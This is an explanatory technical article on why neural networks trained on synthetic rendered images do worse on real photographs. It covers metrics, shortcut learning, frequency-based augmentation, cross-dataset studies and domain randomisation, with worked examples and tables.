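# The sim-to-real gap in networks trained on synthetic images, and the use of noise and manufacturing errors to close it

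## Training on simulated images and testing on real ones

A synthetic image is one that a computer renders from a 3D model of a scene. Engineers use these images to train neural networks to find parts in a bin, spot scratches on a painted surface or work out a strawberry's orientation before a robot picks it. Once the 3D models exist, the images take little effort to produce, and each comes with exact labels because the rendering program also stores the position of everything in the scene. Many networks trained this way do worse on real photographs than on new simulated images. This drop in performance is the sim-to-real gap, also known as the reality gap or the synthetic-to-real gap. Attempts to close it include randomising the colours and lighting in scenes and simulating camera noise and manufacturing errors.

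### From a 3D model to a labelled picture

*SynthRender and I-AsSET* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source image generator, built on the 3D program Blender, whose steps are fairly typical. To make a training image of a screw lying among other small parts, the generator starts from the screw's CAD model, the design file that gives its exact shape. A designer assigns the model a material, a set of numbers for properties such as colour and roughness that determine how the surface reflects light. The program then draws a random position and rotation for each part, rejecting any placement in which parts overlap or too much of a part falls outside the picture. It can also let the parts drop under simulated gravity until they come to rest. Three lamps light the scene, and a panoramic photograph wrapped around it supplies the ambient light. Finally, a virtual camera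 captures the image with a set resolution and sensor width and a random aperture, distance and height.

Ray tracing turns this arrangement into an image. For each pixel, the renderer sends rays from the camera into the scene, finds the surface each ray strikes, follows the ray as it bounces, and adds up the light that would travel back along that path. SynthRender uses path tracing, a form of ray tracing in which the bounces are random and the renderer averages over many paths.

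The labels need no extra work. Alongside the colours, the program writes out the distance to every surface, a mask showing which pixels belong to which object, and each object's identity and pose. A bounding box follows from simple geometry. If a point of the screw lies at $(X, Y, Z)$ relative to the camera, with $Z$ the distance straight ahead, an ideal camera puts it at pixel

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_y,$$

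where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(c_x, c_y)$ the centre of the image. *Reading the Table* (2026), on a robot that plays a card game, describes this projection as the step that makes labelling fully automatic.

Synthetic images are appealing because they save the work of labelling by hand. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition*, filmed workers assembling a vacuum pump and labelled 53,569 frames by hand to test their system. They recorded which objects each frame contained but drew no boxes around them. Their 27,300 rendered images had automatically generated boxes around every part and tool.

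Tao and Choi (2026), in *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real*, point out that photographs of defects are scarce because factories try hard not to produce them, and that a new product may need inspection before anyone has taken many pictures of it. Some labels also can't be made by hand. Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026), in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, note that nobody can read an object's full pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for rotation, exactly off a photograph. Rendering can take a long time, though. One dataset they describe had millions of frames and took about a week on six graphics processors.

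### How researchers score the networks

An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class name and a confidence. To decide whether a box counts as correct, evaluators compute its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but sits 20 pixels to the right. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction would count as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

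Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

with $TP$ the number of correct detections, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the missed objects. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) boils that trade-off down to one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence cut-off falls. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes, though many authors write AP for both.

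mAP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while mAP50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) report both in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, because mAP50 mostly reflects whether the class is right and mAP50:95 mostly reflects how tightly the box fits.

Other networks output a picture, for instance one with the noise or the lens blur removed. The usual score there is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

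$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the output and the original, pixel by pixel, and $M$ is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. A root-mean-square error of 10 brightness levels gives about 28 decibels, and halving the error adds 6. The formula needs an original that lines up with the output exactly. A simulator supplies one for every image; with a real camera it can be hard to get.

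### What the gap measures

For a network $f$, let $E_{\text{sim}}(f)$ be its error on simulated test images that it did not train on, and $E_{\text{real}}(f)$ its error on real images for the same task. The sim-to-real gap is

$$G(f) = E_{\text{real}}(f) - E_{\text{sim}}(f).$$

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call a quantity of this kind the performance gap. They reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real worlds, which one could measure without a trained network, for example by the PSNR between a simulated image and its real counterpart. The distinction is worth keeping because a simulator can be visibly wrong in ways that don't hurt a given network. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that successful transfer does not require a perfect copy of reality.

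Zhang and colleagues measured the gap directly by testing the same pump detector on rendered and real images. On held-out rendered images, its precision was 99.46% and its recall was 98.54%. On real frames, precision was 97.38% but recall fell to 75.49%, so the detector made few false detections but missed about a quarter of the parts. Zhang and colleagues suspect reflections from the pump's metal surfaces, which are hard to render accurately. Lighting also affected recall on the real frames, which was 85.33% with the workbench lamp on and 65.65% with it off.

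Nobody could have predicted that loss from the simulated score. A held-out simulated test set contains new images, but they are made with the same models, materials and virtual camera as the training set. Testing on them can show that a network has memorised particular pictures, but not that all the simulated pictures lack something that real ones have. Araya-Martinez and colleagues trained detectors on two different synthetic datasets. Both detectors scored 99.3 mAP50 on held-out synthetic images, but on real images one scored 95.1 and the other 92.5.

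The algebra makes the same point. Prakash, Debnath and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation*, split the real error into three terms. Write $z$ for the internal features that a network computes from an image, $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ for how often those features occur in simulated and real images, and $e_s$ and $e_r$ for the errors on each side. Then

$$E_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{\int p(z)\,e_s\,dz}_{E_{\text{sim}}} + \int q(z)\,(e_r - e_s)\,dz + \int \big(q(z) - p(z)\big)\,e_s\,dz.$$

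The second term is the extra error the network makes on real images compared with simulated images that have the same features. The third arises because real images have a different mix of features. A simulated test set estimates only the first term, so it cannot measure the gap, which is the sum of the other two. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) therefore argues that only test data from the real distribution can settle whether synthetic data help.

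The real test set may be harder than the simulated one, with more clutter or worse light, so even a network with no simulated training would score lower on it. The gap as defined combines this difference in difficulty with the sim-to-real mismatch itself. Careful protocols at least hold everything else constant. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), which covers choosing detectors for drone images, fixes the network's weights, the preprocessing and the scoring software in advance and forbids retuning between the real and synthetic tests. A small gap can also mislead, so the real score must be reported alongside it, because a network that fails equally on both tests has a gap of zero.

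Many papers also use "sim-to-real gap" for a second comparison, in which researchers train one network on synthetic images and another on real images, then test both on the same real images. This avoids the problem of unequal test sets, but it instead measures how much performance a developer loses by not collecting real training data. Zhang and colleagues also made this comparison, using image classifiers trained on sets of about equal size. The classifier trained on real frames recognised 78.4% of assembly steps, and the one trained on synthetic frames recognised 31.2%.

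The result depends heavily on how many simulated and real images the network trains on. Fokkinga and colleagues tested a detector on 449 real images covering 15 classes of military vehicle. Its mAP50 was 26.6 after training on 2,250 rendered images, 62.9 with 8 real photographs per class (120 in total) and 83.1 with 24 per class. The detector had already trained on large collections of real photographs, which probably helps explain why 120 more beat 2,250 rendered images by so much.

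### Four sources of mismatch

Recent reviews treat the gap as a case of domain shift, the general problem of using a network on data unlike its training data. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, trace it to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor characteristics, background and scene composition. Sinha and colleagues divide the design of a synthetic dataset into scene content, appearance and sensing. Neither list has a separate category for physical parts that deviate from their drawings, which Tao and Choi do include, so a division into four categories is more useful.

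Scene content means which objects are present, how many there are, where they are, and which ones hide others. In real assembly, a hand is nearly always covering something. When Zhang and colleagues left the moving hands and parts out of their renders and showed only the finished state of each assembly step, the whole system's accuracy on real video dropped from 92.4% to 65.7%.

Appearance covers colour, texture, lighting and reflection. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026), a benchmark for multi-camera tracking indoors, reports that models trained only on images from NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim overfit to its lighting, materials and textures.

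Many fast simulators assume an ideal pinhole camera. Aljalbout and colleagues list the effects of real cameras that this omits, including rolling shutter, where the sensor reads its rows one after another and so bends the outline of anything moving quickly.

The fourth source is hardware and part geometry. A design file describes a perfect part, and a simulated rig is perfectly assembled. SynthRender always aims its virtual camera exactly at a reference point in the scene, so its images lack the small pointing error of a camera mounted slightly crooked. Araya-Martinez and colleagues suggest adding this error.

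These categories overlap, since rust on a screw changes both its shape and its look. Authors also disagree on the names. Prakash and colleagues call the second term of their equation the content gap and the third the appearance gap. They count texture as appearance, whereas *Automating 3D Dataset Generation with Neural Radiance Fields* (2025) credits random textures with reducing the content gap. The equation doesn't require either usage, because a change in the number of objects would also shift a network's features.

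The division is still useful because a remedy for one source of the gap can fail against another. Prakash and colleagues tested this on simple scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, where the task was to name the spatial relations between objects. When the training and target scenes differed only in the number and placement of objects, re-rendering the training scenes to copy the target layouts raised recall from 0.76 to 0.996, while a method that aligned appearance made the results worse. When the scenes differed only in colour and texture, the appearance method raised recall from 0.339 to 0.938, and copying layouts brought no significant gain. Both the training and target scenes were computer-generated, so the experiment tests the reasoning behind the division more than how well the remedies work on real images.

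### Four families of remedy

Better simulation makes synthetic images more like real ones by modelling materials, light, sensors or part shapes more accurately. Domain randomisation draws the simulator's settings at random for each training image, in the hope that a real photograph will look like one more variation. Domain adaptation uses real images, often unlabelled, to shift the training images or the network's internal features towards the real domain. Fine-tuning takes a network trained on synthetic images and trains it further on a small set of labelled real ones.

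The methods differ in how much real data they need. Domain adaptation needs at least some real reference images, as *Reading the Table* notes, and fine-tuning needs real images with labels. Randomisation and better simulation can work without either, which permits zero-shot transfer, meaning use on real data after training on no real data from the task. Improving a simulation usually requires measuring the real camera or part, but that is far less work than labelling thousands of photographs. Aljalbout and colleagues instead divide the methods into those that reduce the difference between simulation and reality and those that accept the difference and make the network robust to it.

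Researchers also use these terms differently. Araya-Martinez and colleagues call building 3D models from photographs of the parts "domain adaptation", but under the definitions above it is better simulation. Adding noise or manufacturing errors can either improve the simulation, as when a developer measures one camera's noise and adds exactly that to the renders, or randomise it, as when the developer adds noise of random strength.

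## Why networks trained on clean rendered images fail on real data

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its error on the training images, so the network comes to rely on any cue that helps predict the labels there, whether or not that cue works outside the simulator. Suppose every door in a simulated building has the same wood grain. A detector can find all of them by responding to that grain, but a detector that relies on it would miss a real door painted white.

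### A worked example with two cues

A regression with two inputs illustrates this numerically. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Cue 1 is $x_1 = y + n_1$, where the noise $n_1$ has mean zero and variance 0.25 both in simulation and in reality. Cue 2 is $x_2 = y + n_2$. In the simulator $n_2$ is always zero, so cue 2 equals the label, but in reality $n_2$ has variance 1. Cue 1 might be an object's outline, partly hidden by clutter, and cue 2 its surface texture, which the renderer always reproduces perfectly.

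A linear rule predicts $\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. If the two noises are independent, with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, its mean squared error is

$$E = (1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 v_1 + w_2^2 v_2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives $w_i v_i = 1 - w_1 - w_2$, so each weight is the same constant divided by that cue's noise variance. Adding up the weights and solving for the constant gives

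$$w_i = \frac{1/v_i}{1 + \sum_j 1/v_j}.$$

On clean simulated data, $v_2$ goes to zero, so $w_2$ goes to 1 and $w_1$ goes to 0, and least squares uses cue 2 alone. The resulting rule makes no errors in the simulator, even on held-out examples, but its error on real data is 1.0, the same as always answering zero. More simulated data of the same kind can't help, because the weights are already optimal for the simulator.

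The remedy is to add noise to cue 2 during training. With noise of variance 1, the values of $1/v_i$ are 4 and 1, so the weights are $4/6$ and $1/6$ and the real error falls to 0.167. Other amounts of noise give the following results.

| Variance added to cue 2 in training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Error on clean simulated data | Error on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.667 | 0.022 | 0.467 |
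| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.048 | 0.181 | 0.184 |

Anyone who chose among these four rules by their clean simulated scores would pick the worst one for real use.

In the table, too little noise does far more harm than too much because cue 1 is accurate enough to use alone. A rule that ignores cue 2 has an error of only 0.2. The opposite would be true if cue 1 had variance 4 and cue 2 had a real variance of only 0.05. The rule trained on clean data would then have a real error of 0.05, while a rule trained with so much noise that it ignores cue 2 would have an error of 0.8. The example also assumes that the developer knows which cue to disturb, which is usually the hard part.

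### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set made the same way wouldn't show which rule the network had learned.

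Shortcuts also occur in real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia-detection network that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and then used that hospital's pneumonia rate. But shortcuts are especially easy to create with a simulator, because any setting the designer doesn't think to vary has the same value in every image.

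A network can use a rendering artefact as a shortcut for telling classes apart only if the artefact differs between them. For example, it could detect doors by a single wood texture that appears on every door and nowhere else, but not by a slight excess of smoothness that all the rendered images share.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) proves that a flexible enough classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible on real images that lie where synthetic ones never fall. No score computed from synthetic data can rule this out, however many synthetic images there are.

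They also built such classifiers by using four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, then training networks on the generated images with correct labels and the real photographs with inverted ones. The networks had error rates of up to 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. Nobody would get such a network by accident, and the images came from generative models instead of ray tracing, but the experiment shows that the classifiers described by the theorem can be built in practice.

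In ordinary training, error on synthetic images tracks error on real ones much more closely. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on synthetic images alone, the two errors rose and fell together, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92 for one generator. A simulated score can therefore help to choose between networks trained on the same synthetic data, but it is a poor guide to choosing between datasets, as the tie between Araya-Martinez and colleagues' two detectors showed.

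Error on real images can be bounded again if the network's output can't change too abruptly. Let $f(x)$ be the score whose sign decides the class, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images. If the network classifies a synthetic image $x$ correctly, its decision can't flip within a distance of $|f(x)|/L$ of $x$. If the true class doesn't change near $x$ either, the network also classifies every real image close enough to $x$ correctly. The extra error on real images is then at most the probability that a real image lies outside all of these neighbourhoods. This is a formal argument for varied synthetic images, since spreading them out leaves fewer real images outside the neighbourhoods. It doesn't establish how many synthetic images are needed, and for pictures with millions of pixels the number could be impractically large.

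### A door detector with one door texture

NVIDIA describes a door-detection network that had learned a shortcut. The construction technology firm Trimble wanted Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to recognise doors inside buildings. NVIDIA's engineers imported a 3D model of an indoor space, added realistic materials and furniture, and rendered 500 ray-traced images. The doors stood open at random angles, but their texture and the lighting never changed. A detector trained on these images scored 5% average precision on about 1,000 real images.

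The engineers suspected that the network had overfitted to the door texture, so they tested it on simulated doors with other textures, where it also did poorly. The renderer was the same and only the texture had changed, so a general difference between renders and photographs can't explain this failure.

For the next version, the engineers drew the door texture at random from 30 wood-like ones and varied the position, strength and colour of the ceiling lights. They also added metal handles, kick plates and frames to give the network cues other than a door's rectangular shape. The score rose to 57%, again with 500 training images. The detector still mistook potted plants and QR codes for doors, and did badly in corridors with several doors in a row. So the engineers put QR codes and other patterns on the walls, varied the floors, ceilings and colour temperature of the lights, and added plants,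 carts and two corridor cameras. Training on 4,000 images of this scene raised the score to about 87%.

The jump from 5% to 57% is good evidence that missing variation was a large part of the problem, since the number of images and the training settings stayed the same. The handles and frames also made the doors more realistic, so variation may not account for all of the gain. The last step is harder to interpret because it used eight times as many images and made many changes at once. The engineers also chose those changes by looking at errors on the real test images, so even though no real image entered the training set, 87% is probably an optimistic estimate for a building they had never seen.

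### Texture and high frequencies

Someone had to look at the failures to find the missing variation in the door images. In *PASTA*, Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022) instead looked for a general statistical difference between synthetic and real images. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests).

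For each image, Chattopadhyay and colleagues took the logarithm of the Fourier amplitudes, computed the standard deviation within a band of frequencies, and averaged the result over the dataset. In the high-frequency band, the amplitudes varied clearly less in images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* than in three sets of real street photographs: Cityscapes, Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD) and Mapillary. Other pairs of synthetic and real datasets showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that rendered surfaces such as roads have too little fine texture. However, the statistic measures variation within single images, so it is only indirect evidence about how much a dataset varies from one image to the next.

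Their remedy, PASTA, transforms each training image, multiplies every amplitude by a random number, keeps the original phases and transforms back. Earlier research had found that phase carries most of an image's content, so objects should stay recognisable. Let $r$ be a wave's frequency as a fraction of the highest one in the image, so that $r$ runs from 0 to 1. The multiplier for that wave comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation

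$$\sigma(r) = \beta + (\alpha r)^k.$$

With the settings $\alpha = 3$, $k = 2$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the standard deviation is 0.25 at the lowest frequency, 2.5 halfway to the highest and 9.25 at the highest. Fine detail therefore changes drastically from one training pass to the next, while the broad layout barely changes.

The main test was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel and is usually scored by intersection over union (IoU) averaged over classes, or mIoU. A standard network trained on the game images scored 28.95 mIoU on Cityscapes without PASTA and 44.12 with it. The IoU for roads, where a problem had been suspected, rose from 45.1 to 84.1. With PASTA, a car detector trained on images from the same game improved from 39.4 to 56.3 mAP50 on Cityscapes.

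These are large gains for a few lines of code, but they don't establish that missing high-frequency variation causes the gap. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues disturbed all frequencies equally, average mIoU over the three real datasets rose by 12.5 points, compared with 16.4 for PASTA. About three quarters of PASTA's gain was therefore possible without disturbing high frequencies more than low ones. Disturbing low frequencies most gave 8.9 mIoU, well below the unmodified baseline's 27.4, but perhaps only because it ruined the images.

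The gains also depend on the data and the network. With SYNTHIA, another synthetic driving dataset, PASTA added only 3.9 points. RandAugment, which applies random changes such as shifts in colour and contrast, did slightly better. Two stronger transformer-based networks gained 7.0 and 4.2 points on Cityscapes. The results do support the idea that networks trained on game images rely too much on the exact look of surfaces, and that altering it helps even when the changes look nothing like the effects of a real camera or road.

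### How much is an ordinary change of camera

Networks also lose accuracy when they are trained on one set of real photographs and tested on another. In *Neural Network Generalization*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) measured both this loss and the loss from synthetic to real images, using the same car detector trained from scratch on 3,000 images at a time. KITTI, BDD and Cityscapes contain real photographs. SYNTHIA's images came from a game engine, while those of Synscapes and ISETAuto were ray-traced. ISETAuto, Liu and colleagues' own system, also simulates the lens and the electronics of a particular sensor. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

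| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 0.895 | 0.254 | 0.353 |
| BDD (real) | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.661 |
| Cityscapes (real) | 0.647 | 0.423 | 0.696 |
| ISETAuto (ray-traced) | 0.617 | 0.473 | 0.586 |
| Synscapes (ray-traced) | 0.389 | 0.306 | 0.416 |
| SYNTHIA (game engine) | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.238 |

On KITTI, a detector trained on ISETAuto's images did almost as well as detectors trained on the other two sets of real photographs. On BDD, it did better than both detectors trained on other real datasets. Much of the apparent sim-to-real gap may therefore be the loss that comes with any change of dataset. Ray tracing alone doesn't reduce the loss to that level, as the Synscapes results show.

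Networks trained on BDD transfer well to Cityscapes, but those trained on Cityscapes transfer poorly to BDD. Liu and colleagues think this may be because BDD's images came from many different cameras, while Cityscapes' came from a single type. If so, a real dataset can lack variety in the same way as a simulated one, and a network trained on it will transfer poorly for the same reason.

However, the comparison is imperfect because the real datasets also differ in their streets and labelling rules. KITTI's annotators labelled only cars above a minimum size, so a network trained on KITTI never learned to report the small cars labelled in the other two test sets.

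Liu and colleagues used the simulator to change only the sensor, and found a gap between two simulated cameras, with no real data involved. A detector trained and tested on images from a simulated 8-bit monochrome sensor scored 0.79, as did one trained and tested on 10-bit images, but the 8-bit detector scored only 0.62 on the 10-bit images. Differences in pixel size and in gamma correction, the brightness curve that a camera applies, also hurt transfer, while the choice of colour filter made almost no difference.

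### What the layers learn

A network trained on renders may learn different internal features from one trained on photographs. In *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023) trained the detector YOLOv3 either on BDD, a dataset of real driving photographs, or on images from *Grand Theft Auto V*. The version trained on game images scored 0.89 mAP50 on the game but 0.12 on BDD. The version trained on BDD scored about 0.43 on BDD and 0.44 on the game.

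They then fed the same 200 real photographs to both networks and compared them layer by layer with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold a layer's outputs in the two networks, with one row per image and each column centred on zero, then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{T}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two layers arrange the images in the same way, up to rotation and scale. In the first 13 layers the similarity was above 0.9. At the three layers that output the detections, it was between 0.05 and 0.2.

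The comparison doesn't establish that synthetic training leaves the early layers intact and spoils the late ones. Both networks started from the same backbone, the part that extracts features, which had already trained on real photographs. Freezing that backbone during synthetic training made no difference to the scores, so the early layers may look alike simply because they hardly changed. Two networks trained on the same game images, one with a frozen backbone and one without, also differed most in their late layers. Ljungqvist and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of synthetic data from that of using a different dataset. They also compared the networks on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the 416 by 416 used in training.

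*4D Point Splatting for mmWave Radar Micro-Doppler Differentiable Rendering* (Armouti, Qian and Nandakumar, 2026) deals with part of this by measuring how much two real-trained networks differ from each other. Its networks locate a person's joints from radar instead of camera images. On one dataset, networks trained on simulated radar scored 38.4 AP on real recordings, against 65.6 for networks trained on real ones. Yet by one standard measure, the features of simulation-trained and real-trained networks were 1.05 to 1.17 times as far apart as those of two real-trained networks that differed only in their random starting point.

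Armouti and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the input: the network has learned roughly the right features, but they don't work properly on real recordings because these look too different from the simulated ones. This can't fully explain the drop. When they froze the features and fitted a new final layer on real data, features learned from simulation still gave 1.30 times the error of features learned from real data, compared with 2.50 times for an untrained network. Their simulator also fits each scene to a real recording, so its output is much closer to reality than game images are to BDD.

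The two studies do not settle how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the way the last layers use them. Hofmeijer and colleagues favour the last layers as the cause, partly because that would explain why a few real images can help so much.

### Wrong shapes and wrong light

A simulator can also be wrong about the objects it renders. Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues (2023) tested this in a controlled setting in *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*. They photographed household objects on a table, recorded the room and the positions of the lamps, and built a simulated copy of the scene. A detector trained on clean renders from this copy scored 81.9 mAP on the real photographs, compared with 87.6 for one trained on real photographs. They attribute the difference to how tightly the bounding boxes fit.

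The clean renders showed only one room with one set of lamps. They worked anyway because the surroundings in the real test photographs varied just as little. Lack of variety hurts performance when the real data vary more than the simulated data. The same detector scored 67.2 on photographs of the objects in other places, and 37.8 on video frames in which several objects partly hid one another. Some of that drop must come from the pictures being harder, but it is unclear how much, because there is no score for a detector trained on real photographs.

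Sudhakar and colleagues then gave the 3D models defects that are common when artists build them from photographs. Dimming the light to a tenth had almost no effect on the matched test, and holes in the models lowered the score by at most 3 points. The score fell to about 70 with heavily blurred textures, to 72.9 with wrong lighting baked into the textures, and to 65.7 with strongly distorted surfaces. These averages include some near-total failures. With distorted surfaces, the score for a pitcher fell from 90.4 to 4.7, and the detector mostly mistook it for a coffee can.

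Wrong geometry and wrong textures therefore cause failures even when the room, the lamps and the camera positions all match. More variety in those settings would probably not have improved the results for the pitcher, because its shape was wrong. Wrong geometry or textures and a change of setting also make each other worse. On the matched photographs, the strongest distortion lowered the score by 16 points, and moving the undistorted detector to other places lowered it by 15. Together they lowered it by 62 points, to 20.3, about twice the sum of the separate losses.

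## Randomising the simulated scene

NVIDIA's engineers improved their door detector by varying a texture and the lighting, which they had kept fixed in their first renders. Domain randomisation extends this to any setting the developer can't know in advance, such as lamp colour or the exact camera angle.

### The procedure

Let $\xi$ be the full list of settings that define one simulated scene, such as the position of each object, the colour of each surface, the strength of the lamps and the angle of the camera. The developer chooses a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ over them, usually by giving each setting a range and making all values in it equally likely. Training then repeats four steps:

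1. Draw settings $\xi$ at random from $p$.
2. Render the image $R(\xi)$.
3. Read the correct label $y(\xi)$ off the same settings.
4. Run the network $f_\theta$ on the image, measure its error with a loss function $\ell$, and adjust the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error.

Over many repetitions, this minimises the expected loss over the distribution of settings:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(R(\xi)),\, y(\xi)\big)\Big].$$

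Many developers first render a fixed set of images and then train on it repeatedly, which replaces the expectation with an average over those images. They can still change some things each time they use an image. *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (2026) compares a network trained with new zoom, colour changes, pixel noise and camera errors at every step with one trained without them. On simulated validation scenes, the network trained with these changes reached an IoU of 0.909. The one trained without them ended at 0.570, although it scored 0.898 on its training images.

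The correct answer to "where is the cube?" depends on the cube's position, not its colour. Randomising the colour in every image therefore works like adding noise to cue 2 in the two-cue worked example, pushing the network towards cues that remain reliable, such as shape.

The ranges also affect how the network interprets an image. With squared error, the best possible network outputs the average label of all the simulated scenes that could have produced the image, $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid R(\xi) = x\,]$. Suppose the network estimates the size of a steel ball, and the simulator places the camera anywhere between 30 cm and 2 m from it. A small ball close up and a large ball far away can then look identical, so the network can only output an average of their sizes. If the camera were always 50 cm away, the network could tell the two balls apart.

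### What covering reality would require

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the method's hypothesis that if the simulator varies enough, the network may treat the real world as one more variation. In the probabilistic version given by Hofmeijer and colleagues, the real domain lies inside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of images that the simulator has some chance of producing.

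Taken literally, this would require settings that reproduce each real photograph exactly, which a crude renderer can't do with any choice of colours and lamps. It could be enough for the network's internal features for a real image to resemble its features for rendered images with the same label. A network that has learned to ignore texture may meet this weaker condition even when every texture in the simulator is wrong.

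Covering the range of each setting also doesn't cover the combinations of settings. Suppose a simulator has ten settings and the real values always lie in one particular half of each range. Only one rendered image in 1,024 would have all ten settings in the correct half, or about 49 images in a set of 50,000. The method therefore depends on the network learning about each setting more or less separately.

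Networks can tolerate some values outside the ranges used in training. In *Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras*, camera pose errors four times as large as in training lowered IoU only from 0.912 to 0.873. The network was more sensitive to the camera's position. Training had kept the camera within 2 m of the centre line, and IoU was still 0.88 at 2.5 m but only 0.48 at 3 m. These tests were all in simulation, so they measure the effect of out-of-range values without the other differences between simulated and real images.

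### Blocks on a table

Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine had already flown a real quadcopter indoors with a network trained in a simulation that used about 200 mostly realistic materials. Tobin and colleagues, at OpenAI and UC Berkeley, wanted to know whether the approach was precise enough for grasping and whether it needed realistic materials. They trained a separate network for each of eight simple block shapes, including a cone, a cube and a hexagonal prism. Each network had to find the position of its block on a table from a single webcam image.

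| Setting | What the simulator drew for each training image |
|---|---|
| Other objects on the table | 0 to 10 geometric shapes |
| Textures of the objects, table, floor, background and robot | One random colour, a gradient between two, or a checker pattern of two |
| Camera position | Anywhere in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around a rough estimate |
| Camera direction | Up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) off in each direction |
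| Field of view | Up to 5% wider or narrower |
| Lamps | Number, position, direction and strength of highlights |
| Image noise | Type and amount |

The images came from the renderer built into the physics simulator MuJoCo and were not meant to look realistic. A robot arm, for example, could have a pink and green check pattern. The height of the table stayed fixed because a network can't reliably judge both height and distance from a single uncalibrated camera.

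For the real-world test, Tobin and colleagues took 480 webcam images, 60 for each shape. In each set of 60, the block stood alone in 20 images, had other blocks around it in another 20, and was also partly hidden in the last 20. They lined the block up with a grid on the table to get its true position and did not control the lighting.

The detectors' average error was about 1.5 cm on real images and 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones, a gap of roughly 1 cm. The errors were largest when blocks were partly hidden. For a partly hidden tetrahedron they averaged 3.2 cm with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm, so some predictions were far off. Tobin and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and batch size in each experiment and reported the best network, so a first attempt would probably do slightly worse.

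This was still accurate enough for grasping. Using two of the most consistent detectors, a Fetch robot picked up the right block in 38 of 40 attempts in increasingly cluttered scenes. With a detector for a can of Spam, it picked up the can in 9 of 10 attempts among groceries that the detector had never seen.

Tobin and colleagues then removed one kind of variation at a time, training each network on 20,000 images. The table gives each network's average error on real images, in centimetres.

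| Training | Block alone | Other blocks present | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera always in the same place | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects in training | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

When trained without other objects in the scene, the network did nearly as well on a lone block but failed badly in clutter. It had probably learned to find whatever was on the table, which works when there is only one object there.

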